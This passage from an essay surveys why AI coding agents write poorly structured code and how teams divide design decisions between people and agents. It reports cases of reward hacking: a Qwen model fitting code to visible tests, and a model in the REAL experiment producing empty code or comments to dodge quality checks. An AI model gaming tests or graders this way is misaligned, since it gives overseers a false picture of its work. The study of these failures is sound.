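R_i is 1 if the attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and R̄ is the average over all attempts at the task. A positive push makes the attempt's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a model makes six attempts at the bank's transfer bug, and three of them pass a test suite that only tests transfers. Each passing attempt gets a push of +0.5 and each failing one gets −0.5. If one passing attempt puts the balance check in `withdraw`, as a maintainer would want, and the other two put it in `transfer`, all three get +0.5. In total, training reinforces the weaker design twice as strongly because the model tried it twice as often.

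*Needle in the Repo* (2026) gives a small example of a fault that tests can't see. Agents had to extend a C++ function called `add` in three steps, first to handle one number type, then two more, then a fourth. Of 23 agent configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy for each type, roughly like this:

```
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
float add(float a, float b) { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
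long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }
```

A single template would have covered all four types and most later ones:

```
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Both versions pass every test, but the first needs another copy whenever the project adds a type.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because design quality would then stay flat as test scores rose. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen models, ranging from the open Gemma 4 models to Claude Opus 5.5, and found that those with higher test scores also had better design quality. Models that solved more new programming-contest problems wrote code with fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines (correlation −0.96). Those that did better on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, had lower erosion on SlopCodeBench (−0.97).

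These correlations mostly reflect the gap between weak and strong models. Among the strongest models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, erosion had no clear relation to the solve rate. Labs may also train for quality without announcing it, so the correlations don't show that training on tests improves design.

Tests do catch some bad structure. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed training attempts by one of its own models and found signs in 30% of them that the model had fitted its code to the tests it could see. Those attempts solved the task 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Code that handles only the visible cases tends to fail hidden tests, but code that handles every case can pass them even if it contains four copies of the same function.

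### Benefits that arrive after training has ended

A training episode normally covers one task, and the environment is discarded once the model has been graded. Suppose a careful design takes 10 steps to build and 5 for each later change, while a quick one takes 6 to build and 12 for each change. After one change, the careful design has taken 15 steps in total and the quick one 18. But if the episode ends with the first task, only the 10 and the 6 affect training, so the careful design looks wasteful. Similarly, adding another copy was the smallest edit at every stage of the `add` task.

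If this explanation is right, agents should have the most trouble with their own code when later work depends heavily on its structure. Results from Patel and colleagues fit this pattern. When agents built on their own code instead of human code, their average success rate fell by 4.1 points on bug fixes, 6.3 on new features and 8.2 on refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). But the refactoring figure comes from only 70 tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on those tasks with its own code.

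Evidence from real projects fits this less well. Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines receive more bug fixes than human lines, but that the gap builds up in the first few weeks and then stays roughly constant. A structural problem should cause more trouble as a project grows, so an early burst of fixes looks more like the result of ordinary bugs. But refactoring made up a smaller share of the later changes to agents' lines, so some poor structure may remain uncorrected.

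### An incomplete picture of the project

In each session, a coding agent works from its instructions and whatever files it opens. It can't reuse a helper function that it hasn't found, and it doesn't know why an agent chose a particular structure in an earlier session. Naur thought this kind of knowledge existed only in the minds of the people who built the program. If this explanation is right, agents should make fewer design mistakes when they can see more of the code or keep notes about it.

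In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) tested whether agents form an accurate picture of a codebase. The test used three generated Python projects, each with 27 to 30 modules and 70 to 84 connections between them. An agent had 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every third action, it had to write down a map of the modules, their connections and any design rules it had noticed, such as a ban on one module importing another.

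About two-thirds of the connections were import statements. The rest were harder to see. Some modules called functions elsewhere or passed data on, and others loaded modules whose names appeared only in a configuration file. Sapunov scored the maps by F1, the same combination of precision and recall that Sas and colleagues used:

| Who made the map | F1 for connections | F1 for design rules |
|---|---|---|
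| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Simple program that reads configuration files, then follows imports | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The best agents beat the simple program and found most of the design rules, but no agent reported more than 18% of the function calls between modules. An agent needs to know about these calls before it changes what a function does.

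Giving models more code did not always help. When GPT-5.3 Codex received all the files at once, its score for connections fell from 0.68 to 0.46, perhaps because there was too much to sort through, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 0.47 to 0.70. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 0.68 when its earlier maps stayed in view and 0.54 when it drew only a final map, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same either way. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's maps omitted 12 correct connections that its previous map had included.

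Sapunov's experiment was limited to one run per model on each project, and all three projects had the same kind of architecture. The files had uninformative names like `mod_a.py`, although real file names usually give hints. Rewording the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.14, so some of the gaps between models may reflect how they read the instructions.

Memory that lasts between sessions is the obvious remedy, and many tools now let agents save notes and reusable skills. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes keeping a lesson from showing that it improves later decisions, which requires a comparison on new, matched tasks.

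Agents also write poor structure in code they can see, so their limited view of the project can't explain every fault. The fourteen nearly identical branches that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in the forge tool were all inside one function.

### A pull toward familiar designs

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, so it starts out more likely to produce structures that were common in that text. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries at least occasionally, so it can't reinforce an unusual way of dividing code into modules if the model never attempts it.

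This predicts good results where a well-known design suits the problem and trouble where a project needs something else. The first prediction fits the agents' competent copies of famous libraries and of the standard compiler structure. For the second, the evidence suggests that familiarity is a default that instructions can override. In *Precedent or Intent?*, a written rule made agents abandon the existing code's convention in nearly every run. The libraries that GPT-6 Astra designed specifically for agents resembled human ones less and scored slightly better.

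The `add` example shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Most agents wrote one version of the function per type, perhaps because this is a familiar, standard technique in C++, because the tests accepted it, or because each step asked for only one or two new types.

### Requirements that nobody states

The best design for a program depends on how the program will need to change, and the person asking for it often hasn't said or doesn't know. An agent then has to guess, and tests written from the same request won't reveal a bad guess. A human engineer on the team may already know the plans from talking with colleagues.

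The problem also affects training. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from real pull requests and notes that their true purpose may depend on offline discussions, a project's conventions or what its maintainers expect. Some instructions were only a few words long, and others referred to private Slack conversations. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to have faults like these. Removing badly posed tasks improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Those benchmarks measure correctness, so the gain shows that missing information harms training but not that it causes poor design.

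Missing information does not seem to be the main cause of poor design. Supplying it solved most of the problem for the simple convention in *Precedent or Intent?*, but most violations remained when Yu and colleagues gave agents the design rules that applied to their patches. In the `add` task, an agent at the third step already had a good reason to restructure, because it had seen the list of types grow twice.

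### Rewards for code quality

The direct remedy for tests that ignore structure is to grade structure too. Rewarding quality alone fails, though. Kadam describes an experiment called REAL in which a model learned to produce empty code or comments, which have no detectable faults. Training methods therefore usually require a program to pass its tests before its quality earns any reward.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe such a method, which Xiaomi used to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. A second model inspects all the attempts at a task side by side, reads the surrounding code and runs checks where necessary. It scores the attempts that pass on five criteria:

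- whether the approach suits the problem (30%)
- whether the changes are in the right places and complete (25%)
- whether the change is no larger than it needs to be (20%)
- whether it avoids side effects (15%)
- whether it matches the rest of the codebase (10%)

Each passing attempt then gets a factor f between 0.2 and 1, and its push becomes:

A*_i = (1 − R̄) × f_i / f̄

Here f̄ is the average factor among the passing attempts. In the earlier example of six attempts at the bank's bug, if the three passing ones get factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4, the average is 0.75, and their pushes change from 0.5 each to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.27. The total is still 1.5, so it balances the three failures. When Dong and colleagues lowered the pushes without restoring the total, the model's attempts grew much longer and its test results became unstable.

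After 28 training steps, the model passed 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on tests alone. Claude Opus 5 compared the two models' code on 30 tasks and gave the first model an average of 4.03 out of 5 and the second 3.70. The comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the model trained on tests alone had passed 58.5% eight steps earlier and was rapidly getting worse. Opus 5 also used the same five criteria as the grader in training, so the higher score shows that the model learned to meet the grader's criteria.

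Some of the criteria could discourage good design. The grader marks down unrelated refactoring and puts unrequested rewrites in the lowest tier. Maintainers usually dislike such changes too, but an agent trained this way has little reason to reorganize existing code when a new feature doesn't fit its structure.

Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a simpler reward, which required an attempt to pass its tests and raise no warnings from automatic code checkers. Training reduced the 31-billion-parameter model's maintainability warnings from 19.2 to 12.9 per thousand lines of code, when both the trained and untrained versions could make four attempts and keep the best. But a separate AI judge rated the two versions almost equally (4.51 and 4.48 out of 5), so the training reduced warnings without making the code noticeably easier to read.

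The Qwen Team expects this to happen with any fixed reward, because a stronger model finds the differences between what the grader measures and what people want. It argues that labs must therefore keep improving the grader as the model improves. It also trained models on users' reactions to the agent's work, which are closer to what people want, and reported a gain of 13.3 points on one private benchmark. But a user's reaction shortly after a change can't show whether the code's structure will hold up a year later.

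### Training that includes later changes

A lab could address the delayed benefit by giving the agent a task, then a follow-up that builds on its own code, and rewarding it for both. The data for this are starting to exist. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) has an agent attempt each of 1,996 later tasks in real projects twice, once on top of its own earlier changes and once on top of the developers'. The paper uses this setup to evaluate agents, but labs could also use it for training.

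But follow-up success is a weak signal of good design. Suppose a follow-up succeeds 56% of the time on a well-designed program and 50% of the time on a poorly designed one, about the gap Patel and colleagues found for new features. If a model tries each design once, the good design gets the higher reward 28% of the time, the poor one gets it 22% of the time, and the rest are ties. The model would need a great many attempts to learn from such a small difference, and each would take at least twice as much computation as before. On small programs there may be nothing to learn, since erosion at one SlopCodeBench checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next. Longer tasks would probably strengthen the signal but would also make it harder to work out which early decision caused a late failure.

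### Techniques applied while generating code

Without retraining a model, teams can ask for quality in the prompt, have the model plan first or criticize its own draft, add a second agent as reviewer, or give the model warnings from automatic checkers. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Few studies gave the ordinary model an equal number of attempts, so a technique that called the model eight times might have been compared with a single call.

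Kadam therefore tested nine techniques against a simple alternative, best-of-n, which draws n solutions to the same task, discards those that fail the visible tests and keeps the one with the fewest checker warnings. The table shows some results for Claude Opus 5.5. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of four calls. Cognitive complexity, the second measure, is an average per function.

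| Technique | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | AI judge's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.30 |
| Prompt asking for quality | 20.0 | 7.5 | 4.42 |
| Model criticizes and revises its draft | 20.5 | 7.5 | 4.31 |
| Second agent as reviewer | 17.8 | 7.0 | 4.47 |
| Checker warnings fed back to the model | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.53 |
| Best-of-n | 15.3 | 7.3 | 4.73 |

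Every technique produced fewer warnings than the single attempt, but only the checker loop produced fewer than best-of-n. It did not beat best-of-n on complexity or the judge's rating, which suggests that it fixed little beyond what the checkers count. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, might favor its own style, but a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated no technique above best-of-n on more than one of the four models.

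In a broader comparison, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 beat a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, and 22 were clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins over best-of-n.

With only one call, prompts asking for quality raised warnings by 4 to 7 per thousand lines on all four models. This seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, where a prompt listing specific faults to avoid cut erosion by a third or more. But Kadam's tasks were mostly single functions, and the basic prompt already contained each benchmark's quality requirement, so a general instruction had little to add. The re-evaluation measured the quality of short pieces of code, so its results may not apply to dividing a large program into modules.

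Adding agents can make code worse. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) compared six arrangements of agents on 164 short tasks with two GPT-4o models from 2024. Arrangements that added a planner, or a planner and a tester that reviewed code without running it, mostly produced code that was 50% to 130% more complex, with no gain in correctness. Adding a debugger that ran the code did not increase complexity in this way, and adding one to the planner-only arrangement brought complexity back down.

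### A limit of language models or a gap in training

The case that poor design is a limit of language models starts from how they process text. *Are Coding Agents Great Programmers?* (2026), an essay by a developer who produces about three-quarters of their code with Claude Code's help, argues that design requires a view of the whole system over a long period. A model processes only the limited amount of text that fits in its context window, and it gives the most weight to nearby text. Training it to predict the next word also rewards code that fits its immediate surroundings. So agents patch code that a good engineer would reorganize, and a planning mode reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

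Sapunov's results strengthen this case. GPT-5.3 Codex understood the project less well when it had all the files, so a bigger context window would not have helped it. If Naur was right, even a perfect reader of code would miss the reasons that nobody wrote down.

However, next-word prediction is only the first stage of training. Later stages reward a model for a finished result, and the DeepSWE attempts in Dong and colleagues' experiment averaged more than 100 turns. The failures Sapunov found also varied between closely related models, although a limit built into language models should affect them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost a correct connection from its map, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a dozen at once.

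Design quality can improve quickly when correctness doesn't, as it did on Senior SWE-Bench between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This is the best evidence for a training gap. Claude Opus 5.5 designed libraries that were about as useful to other agents as mature ones written by humans. Labs now have practical ways to reward quality during training, and Xiaomi has used one at full scale.

But on Senior SWE-Bench, the share of correct solutions that are also well made has not risen since Opus 4.8. The new rewards grade a patch only when it is submitted. They can teach an agent to reuse existing functions and follow a project's conventions, and there is fairly strong evidence that failures to do so come from training. It is still unclear whether training can also teach an agent to predict which parts of a program will change. The most informative experiment would reward a model for follow-up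 work on its own code, then ask it to design software that has no famous precedent.

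## Which design decisions to hand to AI

Parnas judged a design by how much work later changes would take. If agents do that work, a team can reasonably ask whether design still matters before choosing which decisions to delegate.

### Whether design still matters when machines maintain the code

Many programs will never need to be changed. It doesn't matter if a script that renames a folder of photos is tangled when its author will run it once and delete it. Agents make such programs more common. Anthropic estimates in its *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* that about 27% of its engineers' AI-assisted work consists of tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as building dashboards.

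The argument also applies to programs that do change, if rewriting them takes little work. The careful design in the earlier example took 10 steps to build and 5 for each change, and after a single change it had taken fewer steps in total than the quick one. But suppose an agent never modifies the quick program and instead rebuilds it from an updated specification, taking the original 6 steps each time. After n changes the careful design has taken 10 + 5n steps and the rebuilt program 6 + 6n, so the totals are equal after four changes and the careful design takes fewer steps only from the fifth. If rebuilding took 5 steps, the careful design would always take more steps in total.

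This calculation leaves out checking. A rebuilt program can behave differently wherever the specification leaves something open, so somebody has to test all of it again. After a small change to a well-divided program, most of the code is the same as before. If each rebuild needs 4 extra steps of checking, it takes 10 steps, and the careful design is ahead after the first change, with 15 steps against 16. The case for disposable code therefore depends on how easily a team can verify a new version, as well as how easily an agent can write one.

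Rebuilding software replaces only the code. A shop's order records remain, and so do the programs other companies have written to connect to the shop. Every new version has to work with both.

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a July 2026 discussion among 22 practitioners and academics, who did not settle whether code still has to be maintainable if AI can rewrite whole systems. The three organizers suggest that the need for maintainability may shift to the "harness" (the instructions, company standards and checks that surround the model).

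Matt Webb gave another reason to care about design, in a passage that Simon Willison (2026) quoted. Webb wrote that an agent will eventually solve almost any problem by brute force, but people want quick solutions that later work can build on. For that, agents need good libraries whose interfaces make the right approach the easiest. If Webb is right, agents should do better, or at least cost less to run, in well-structured code.

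### Whether agents work better in well-structured code

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reorganize 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, each 60 to 120 lines long, without changing what they did. A program counted as broken if it then failed the contest's tests. Half of the programs were "healthy", meaning they scored at least 9 out of 10 on CodeHealth, a metric that the CodeScene tool calculates from code smells such as deep nesting. The table shows the share of programs each model broke.

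| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The gap is large for the smaller models, but for the two Claude setups it could be due to chance. Borg and colleagues tested these setups on only 1,000 of the programs to save money, so the study could have missed a small real difference. Claude Code broke few programs partly because it didn't attempt much. In about 65% of the programs that still worked, its changes left the CodeHealth score unchanged, and it often just renamed variables and tidied formatting.

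Trivedi tested six pairs of whole projects. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture and behavior, but one had far more SonarQube warnings. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version and passed about 91% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92% in the messy ones.

The clean versions saved mainly on tasks that involved several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens and returned about half as often to files it had already edited. They saved nothing on tasks centered on one very complex piece of code, because cleaning had spread the same logic over more functions and the agent had to open more files. Results also varied widely, and the clean version was cheaper in only 16 of the 27 tasks that weren't simple controls.

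Two of the four researchers on the first study work at CodeScene, and Trivedi works at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. Both companies sell measures of clean code, so the researchers' failure to find an effect on correctness with stronger models is more credible than a favorable result would have been.

Success does sometimes depend on the code an agent inherits. Patel and colleagues had agents continue from either human or agent code. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64% of those successes were on human code. None of these three experiments set out to vary how a program was divided into modules, which was Parnas's concern. They suggest that tidy code makes a capable agent cheaper to run but probably doesn't make it much more successful on a single task.

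### Three positions on dividing the work

Companies that sell coding agents mostly advise people to make architectural decisions themselves and let agents write the code. In OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team*, a guide for managers, agents write the first version of any well-specified feature and engineers review its design, performance and security. Engineers remain responsible for new abstractions, architectural changes that affect many parts of the system, ambiguous requirements and long-term trade-offs.

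Anthropic reports a similar division among its own engineers, who used AI in roughly 60% of their work but said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of tasks. They handed over work that was easy to check or low-stakes, and kept high-level design and anything that required knowledge of the organization.

Neither company tested whether dividing the work this way produces better software. Both documents describe the models of 2025. OpenAI's guide cites an estimate that the best models could complete a little over two hours of continuous work. Current agents handle much longer tasks, so a boundary based on what agents could do then has probably moved.

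A second position is that agents should propose and people should decide. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for software architects, agents read a project's architecture documents, draft new ones and point out inconsistencies. They cannot commit anything to the main version, and a person must review every draft. Most participants in the July discussion similarly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, answer for them and write the rules that agents follow.

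The weakness of this arrangement is that approving a proposal takes much less thought than making one. Van Heesch and colleagues compare the habit of approving an agent's every request to the way people dismiss cookie banners. One participant added that a workable proposal can stop an architect from looking for a better one.

Others let agents decide within automatically enforced limits. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. According to a commentary also called *Harness Engineering*, the product grew to more than a million lines. Daniel Vaughan's *The Harness Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the code had six layers, from data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top. Custom checks enforced the order of dependencies and gave the agent instructions for repairing violations.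 Other agents searched for violations in the background and submitted fixes.

This is closer to the first position than it looks, since people chose the layers. As one participant in the July discussion put it, "whoever did the harness, did the architecture." The account is a company's description of its own product, with no comparison project. Automatic checks cover only the rules that somebody thought to write down.

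### How practitioners use models for design

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs in Software Design*, collected 3,217 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. They found 291 about design, containing 376 separate tasks. The most common were designing interfaces (19%), choosing or applying a known design pattern (16%) and architecture (14%).

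Developers began about 70% of the tasks by asking for information, a recommendation or a check of an existing design, and the other 30% by asking for code that met a design. Questions about design patterns took a median of two exchanges. Architecture questions took a median of 11, and none ended after one. The longer conversations may have been useful, so they don't show that ChatGPT handled architecture badly.

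A June 2025 survey of practitioners then drew 65 usable replies from 1,130 invitations. People most often valued the models as a better search engine (25 of the 65) and as a way to catch design flaws early (22). Their main complaints were overlong answers (32) and code that didn't run (28). Only eight complained that the models depended too much on being told the context, but all eight had more than five years of experience. That may be because senior people face more questions that depend on the particular project, though eight is a small number. The conversations predate most coding agents, which can read a project directly, so the study describes a period when people mostly used models as advisers.

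Erik Doernenburg tried using an agent to add GitLab support to CCMenu, his Mac application that shows whether a team's software builds are succeeding. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, a similar service. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a fault from his first attempt, in mid-2025, with the Windsurf editor and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Some requests to GitLab need an access token and others don't. In Swift, the program's language, a question mark after a type means that the value may be missing. The agent left it out:

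```
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String) -> URLRequest
```

The mistake surfaced only when later code called the function without a token and the program would not compile. The agent then changed the calling code to pass an empty piece of text whenever the token was missing:

```
requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")
```

This worked, but an empty string now implicitly meant "no token", and every caller had to know that. The right fix was to add one question mark to the function, giving `token: String?`. The compiler would then have made every part of the program handle a missing token in the same way.

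Doernenburg also reports an unnecessary cache, complicated logic for a problem GitLab doesn't have, and several copies of code that builds web addresses, some without a feature needed for testing. He calls the test an anecdote. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 produced better code, though still not of high quality, and he now uses that combination regularly. But code with the faults he found would still pass a test of the new feature, and he noticed them because he knew the program.

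### A request to change a delivery address

The people in the July discussion agreed that an agent needs closer human supervision the more uncertain a decision is and the harder it would be to change. This principle is difficult to apply to a whole feature, because even a short request contains very different kinds of decisions.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to let customers change the delivery address after ordering. The program has modules for accounts, orders, shipping and invoices. Each order holds a number that points to one of the customer's saved addresses:

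```
class Order:
    customer_id: int
    address_id: int
```

The invoices module follows the same number whenever somebody opens an invoice. The shortest way to meet the request is to overwrite the saved address:

```
def change_address(order, new_address):
    addresses[order.address_id] = new_address
```

A test that places an order, changes its address and reads the address back will pass. But suppose a customer has a delivered order from March and a new one from today, and both point to address 7. The function changes the address for both. The March invoice now shows the wrong delivery address, and without a backup the old one is lost.

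The request didn't mention invoices or specify who may change an address, how late they may do it, which module should hold an order's address, or how the shop's partners, such as a price-comparison site that places orders for its users, should ask for the change. The table sorts these decisions by how hard they are to reverse and how they can be judged.

| Decision | Cost of reversing it | What can judge it |
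|---|---|---|
| How to check that the new postcode is valid | Low: edit one function | A test |
| How late a customer may change the address | Low: edit one condition | A person who knows the warehouse, then a test |
| Who may change the address of an order | Low for the code, but parcels already sent to a thief are lost | A person who lists the cases, then tests |
| Which module owns the address of an order | High: move stored data and edit every module that reads it | A person, then an automatic check on dependencies |
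| Whether past invoices keep the old address | Impossible for addresses already overwritten | A person who knows the accounting rules, then a test |
| What the public interface looks like | High once partners use it | A person, then an automatic check for incompatible changes |

The agent can handle the postcode check on its own. It can also guess the deadline for redirecting an order, perhaps "until the parcel leaves the warehouse", since a wrong guess takes a minute to correct. Permissions need more care, even though the code is short, because tests that cover only a customer's own orders won't reveal whether customers can also redirect other people's. *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI, reports that the developers had to systematically audit access control and the separation between customers' data, and enforce both by hand.

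A person should settle the other three decisions before the agent writes the code, though the agent can help by setting out the options. For ownership, a sensible answer is that each order keeps its own copy of the address:

```
class Order:
    customer_id: int
    delivery_address: Address
```

The shop then saves another copy with each invoice on the day it is issued. Once someone decides that an issued invoice never changes, the agent can write a test for that rule, which makes the rule hard for later agents to break by accident.

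For its public interface, the shop could offer partners a general operation that updates any field of an order, or a narrow one that changes only the delivery address. The general one saves work today, but partners may start using it to edit fields the shop never meant to expose, and the shop could then no longer change those fields freely.

Agents have made some design decisions much easier to reverse. Moving the address from one module to another might mean editing eighty files, which an agent can do in an hour. But an agent cannot recover overwritten addresses or make forty partners update their programs. To estimate how hard a decision would be to reverse, a team should therefore look at the stored data and outside programs that depend on it before looking at the amount of code.

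The hardest step is noticing that there is a decision to make. A team can ask the agent to list the open decisions before it writes any code. Several people in the July discussion began with a detailed plan, one of them because an agent given a one-line request fills the gaps with its own assumptions. But the agent's list can be incomplete, and only somebody who knows how the shop produces its invoices is likely to notice that a decision about them is missing.

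### Decisions that nobody reviews

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents already make architectural decisions in seconds, several at a time, without recording the decisions or the reasons for them. When a developer asks for "a todo app with auth", the agent chooses the database, the login system and the hosting. If the team has set no rules, the agent falls back on what was common in its training data. A template may fix the framework in advance, and the tool may determine how the program connects to other services. When an agent splits work among several sub-agents, the split can become the boundary between modules. Switching to another model is also a design choice, since models structure code differently.

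In one study, Claude Code built a customer-service chatbot three times from different prompts. A prompt for answers from a list of frequently asked questions produced 141 lines of code in 2 files. A prompt that required the answers in a fixed data format produced 472 lines in 4 files, including code to check each answer and retry after a failure. The third prompt, which gave the chatbot tools for searching, looking up accounts and passing a customer to a person, produced 827 lines in 6 files, plus a database.

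Konrad and colleagues conclude that wording alone changed the architecture for the same task, but their three prompts asked for different things, and a chatbot that can look up accounts needs more parts than one that can't. They call the example an illustration, not proof. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) followed up by measuring two architectures under four sets of instructions. The effect of the instructions depended on which architecture the agent was changing. The instructions had no effect on one of the two, but it did change when an AI reviewer assessed how well its parts belonged together.

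The proposed remedies are mostly old practices applied earlier. A team can keep decision records, short notes of what it chose, why, and what it rejected. It can require the agent to state the consequences of a choice before writing the code, for example that a fixed answer format will add a checker, a retry mechanism and about 330 lines of code. It can set a size limit beyond which a person has to review the code.

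*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that reading every change never protected the architecture. It cites studies in which reviewers mostly commented on surface defects and style, and recommends protecting the architecture through design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews. This criticism of ordinary review is fair, and the high share of merges without any approval in real projects supports it. But a separate architecture review helps only if somebody knows there is a decision to bring to it, and the agent that overwrote the addresses would have had nothing to report.

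Automatic triggers can fill part of this gap. Konrad and colleagues suggest checks such as blocking new database dependencies until somebody has reviewed them. The shop could require a review for any change to its stored data formats, its public interface or the dependencies between its modules. But the overwriting function changes no data format. The rule would trigger a review only because the feature also adds a public operation, and the reviewer would catch the problem only if they asked about invoices.

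Another reply is that most unreviewed decisions don't matter much. One participant in the July discussion was willing to accept things without fully understanding them as long as the possible damage was limited. This is reasonable for the todo app, but it assumes that someone can estimate the damage, which becomes harder as the team understands its own program less.

### Losing track of how the system works

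*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) calls that fading knowledge "cognitive debt". It distinguishes this from technical debt, which is in the code, and from "intent debt", which is the lack of any written record of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. A well-designed program can still carry cognitive and intent debt.

Storey's main example is a team of students who built a product quickly during a course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated features, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This fits Naur's idea that the theory of a program is in the minds of the people who built it. But the example covers only one team, and students have run into similar trouble without AI.

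The mechanism she proposes is plausible, though. A developer has to form some picture of what code does to write even bad code, but can accept generated code without one. Storey also cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people who adopted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong. A team could therefore lose its understanding without noticing. She suggests watching for signs such as changes with unexpected results, reluctance to touch parts of the system, and newcomers who cannot get up to speed because the documentation describes what the code does but not why.

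Storey agrees that nobody has ever understood the whole of a large system, and asks only that a team collectively understand enough to change it safely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of software engineers' discussions, likewise defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its present and future work requires. By this definition, a team has no cognitive debt for a module it will never need to look inside.

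One participant in the July discussion similarly argued that an architect can be responsible for a component without knowing its internals, if it is well contained and its behavior can be measured from outside. This is the information hiding that Parnas recommended, applied to supervising AI, and it partly answers the objection that design no longer matters. Even if agents could maintain a tangled program, people could not supervise only parts of it, because they would have to understand the whole program to judge any change.

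Developers can also ask an agent to explain the code whenever they need to. The agent can help explain what the code does, but it can't recover reasons that nobody recorded, so Storey wants teams to write them down when they make a decision. She also warns that generated explanations can leave developers only appearing to understand the code. She recommends sessions where developers explain code they didn't write, and suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with a different design when a team has lost track of it, since rebuilding now takes little work.

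Storey's *Cognitive Tours* (2026) presents a tool for the same purpose, which teams use to write guided routes through their code. AI looks for stops that have gone out of date and suggests new ones, but people choose the stops, check them and write the explanations. Storey leaves this work to people because she thinks they learn the system by doing it. She demonstrates the tool on its own code, which shows how it works but not whether teams that use it understand their code better.

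All these practices take up some of the time that agents save, and people disagree about how much time to spend on them. In the July discussion, some avoided AI for certain tasks to keep their skills, and one noted that aviation authorities require pilots to fly regularly without the autopilot. Others saw no reason to do work that a machine could do. How hard a decision is to reverse is a useful guide here too. At the shop, several people should be able to explain how an order, its address and its invoice are connected, but nobody needs to remember how the postcode check works.
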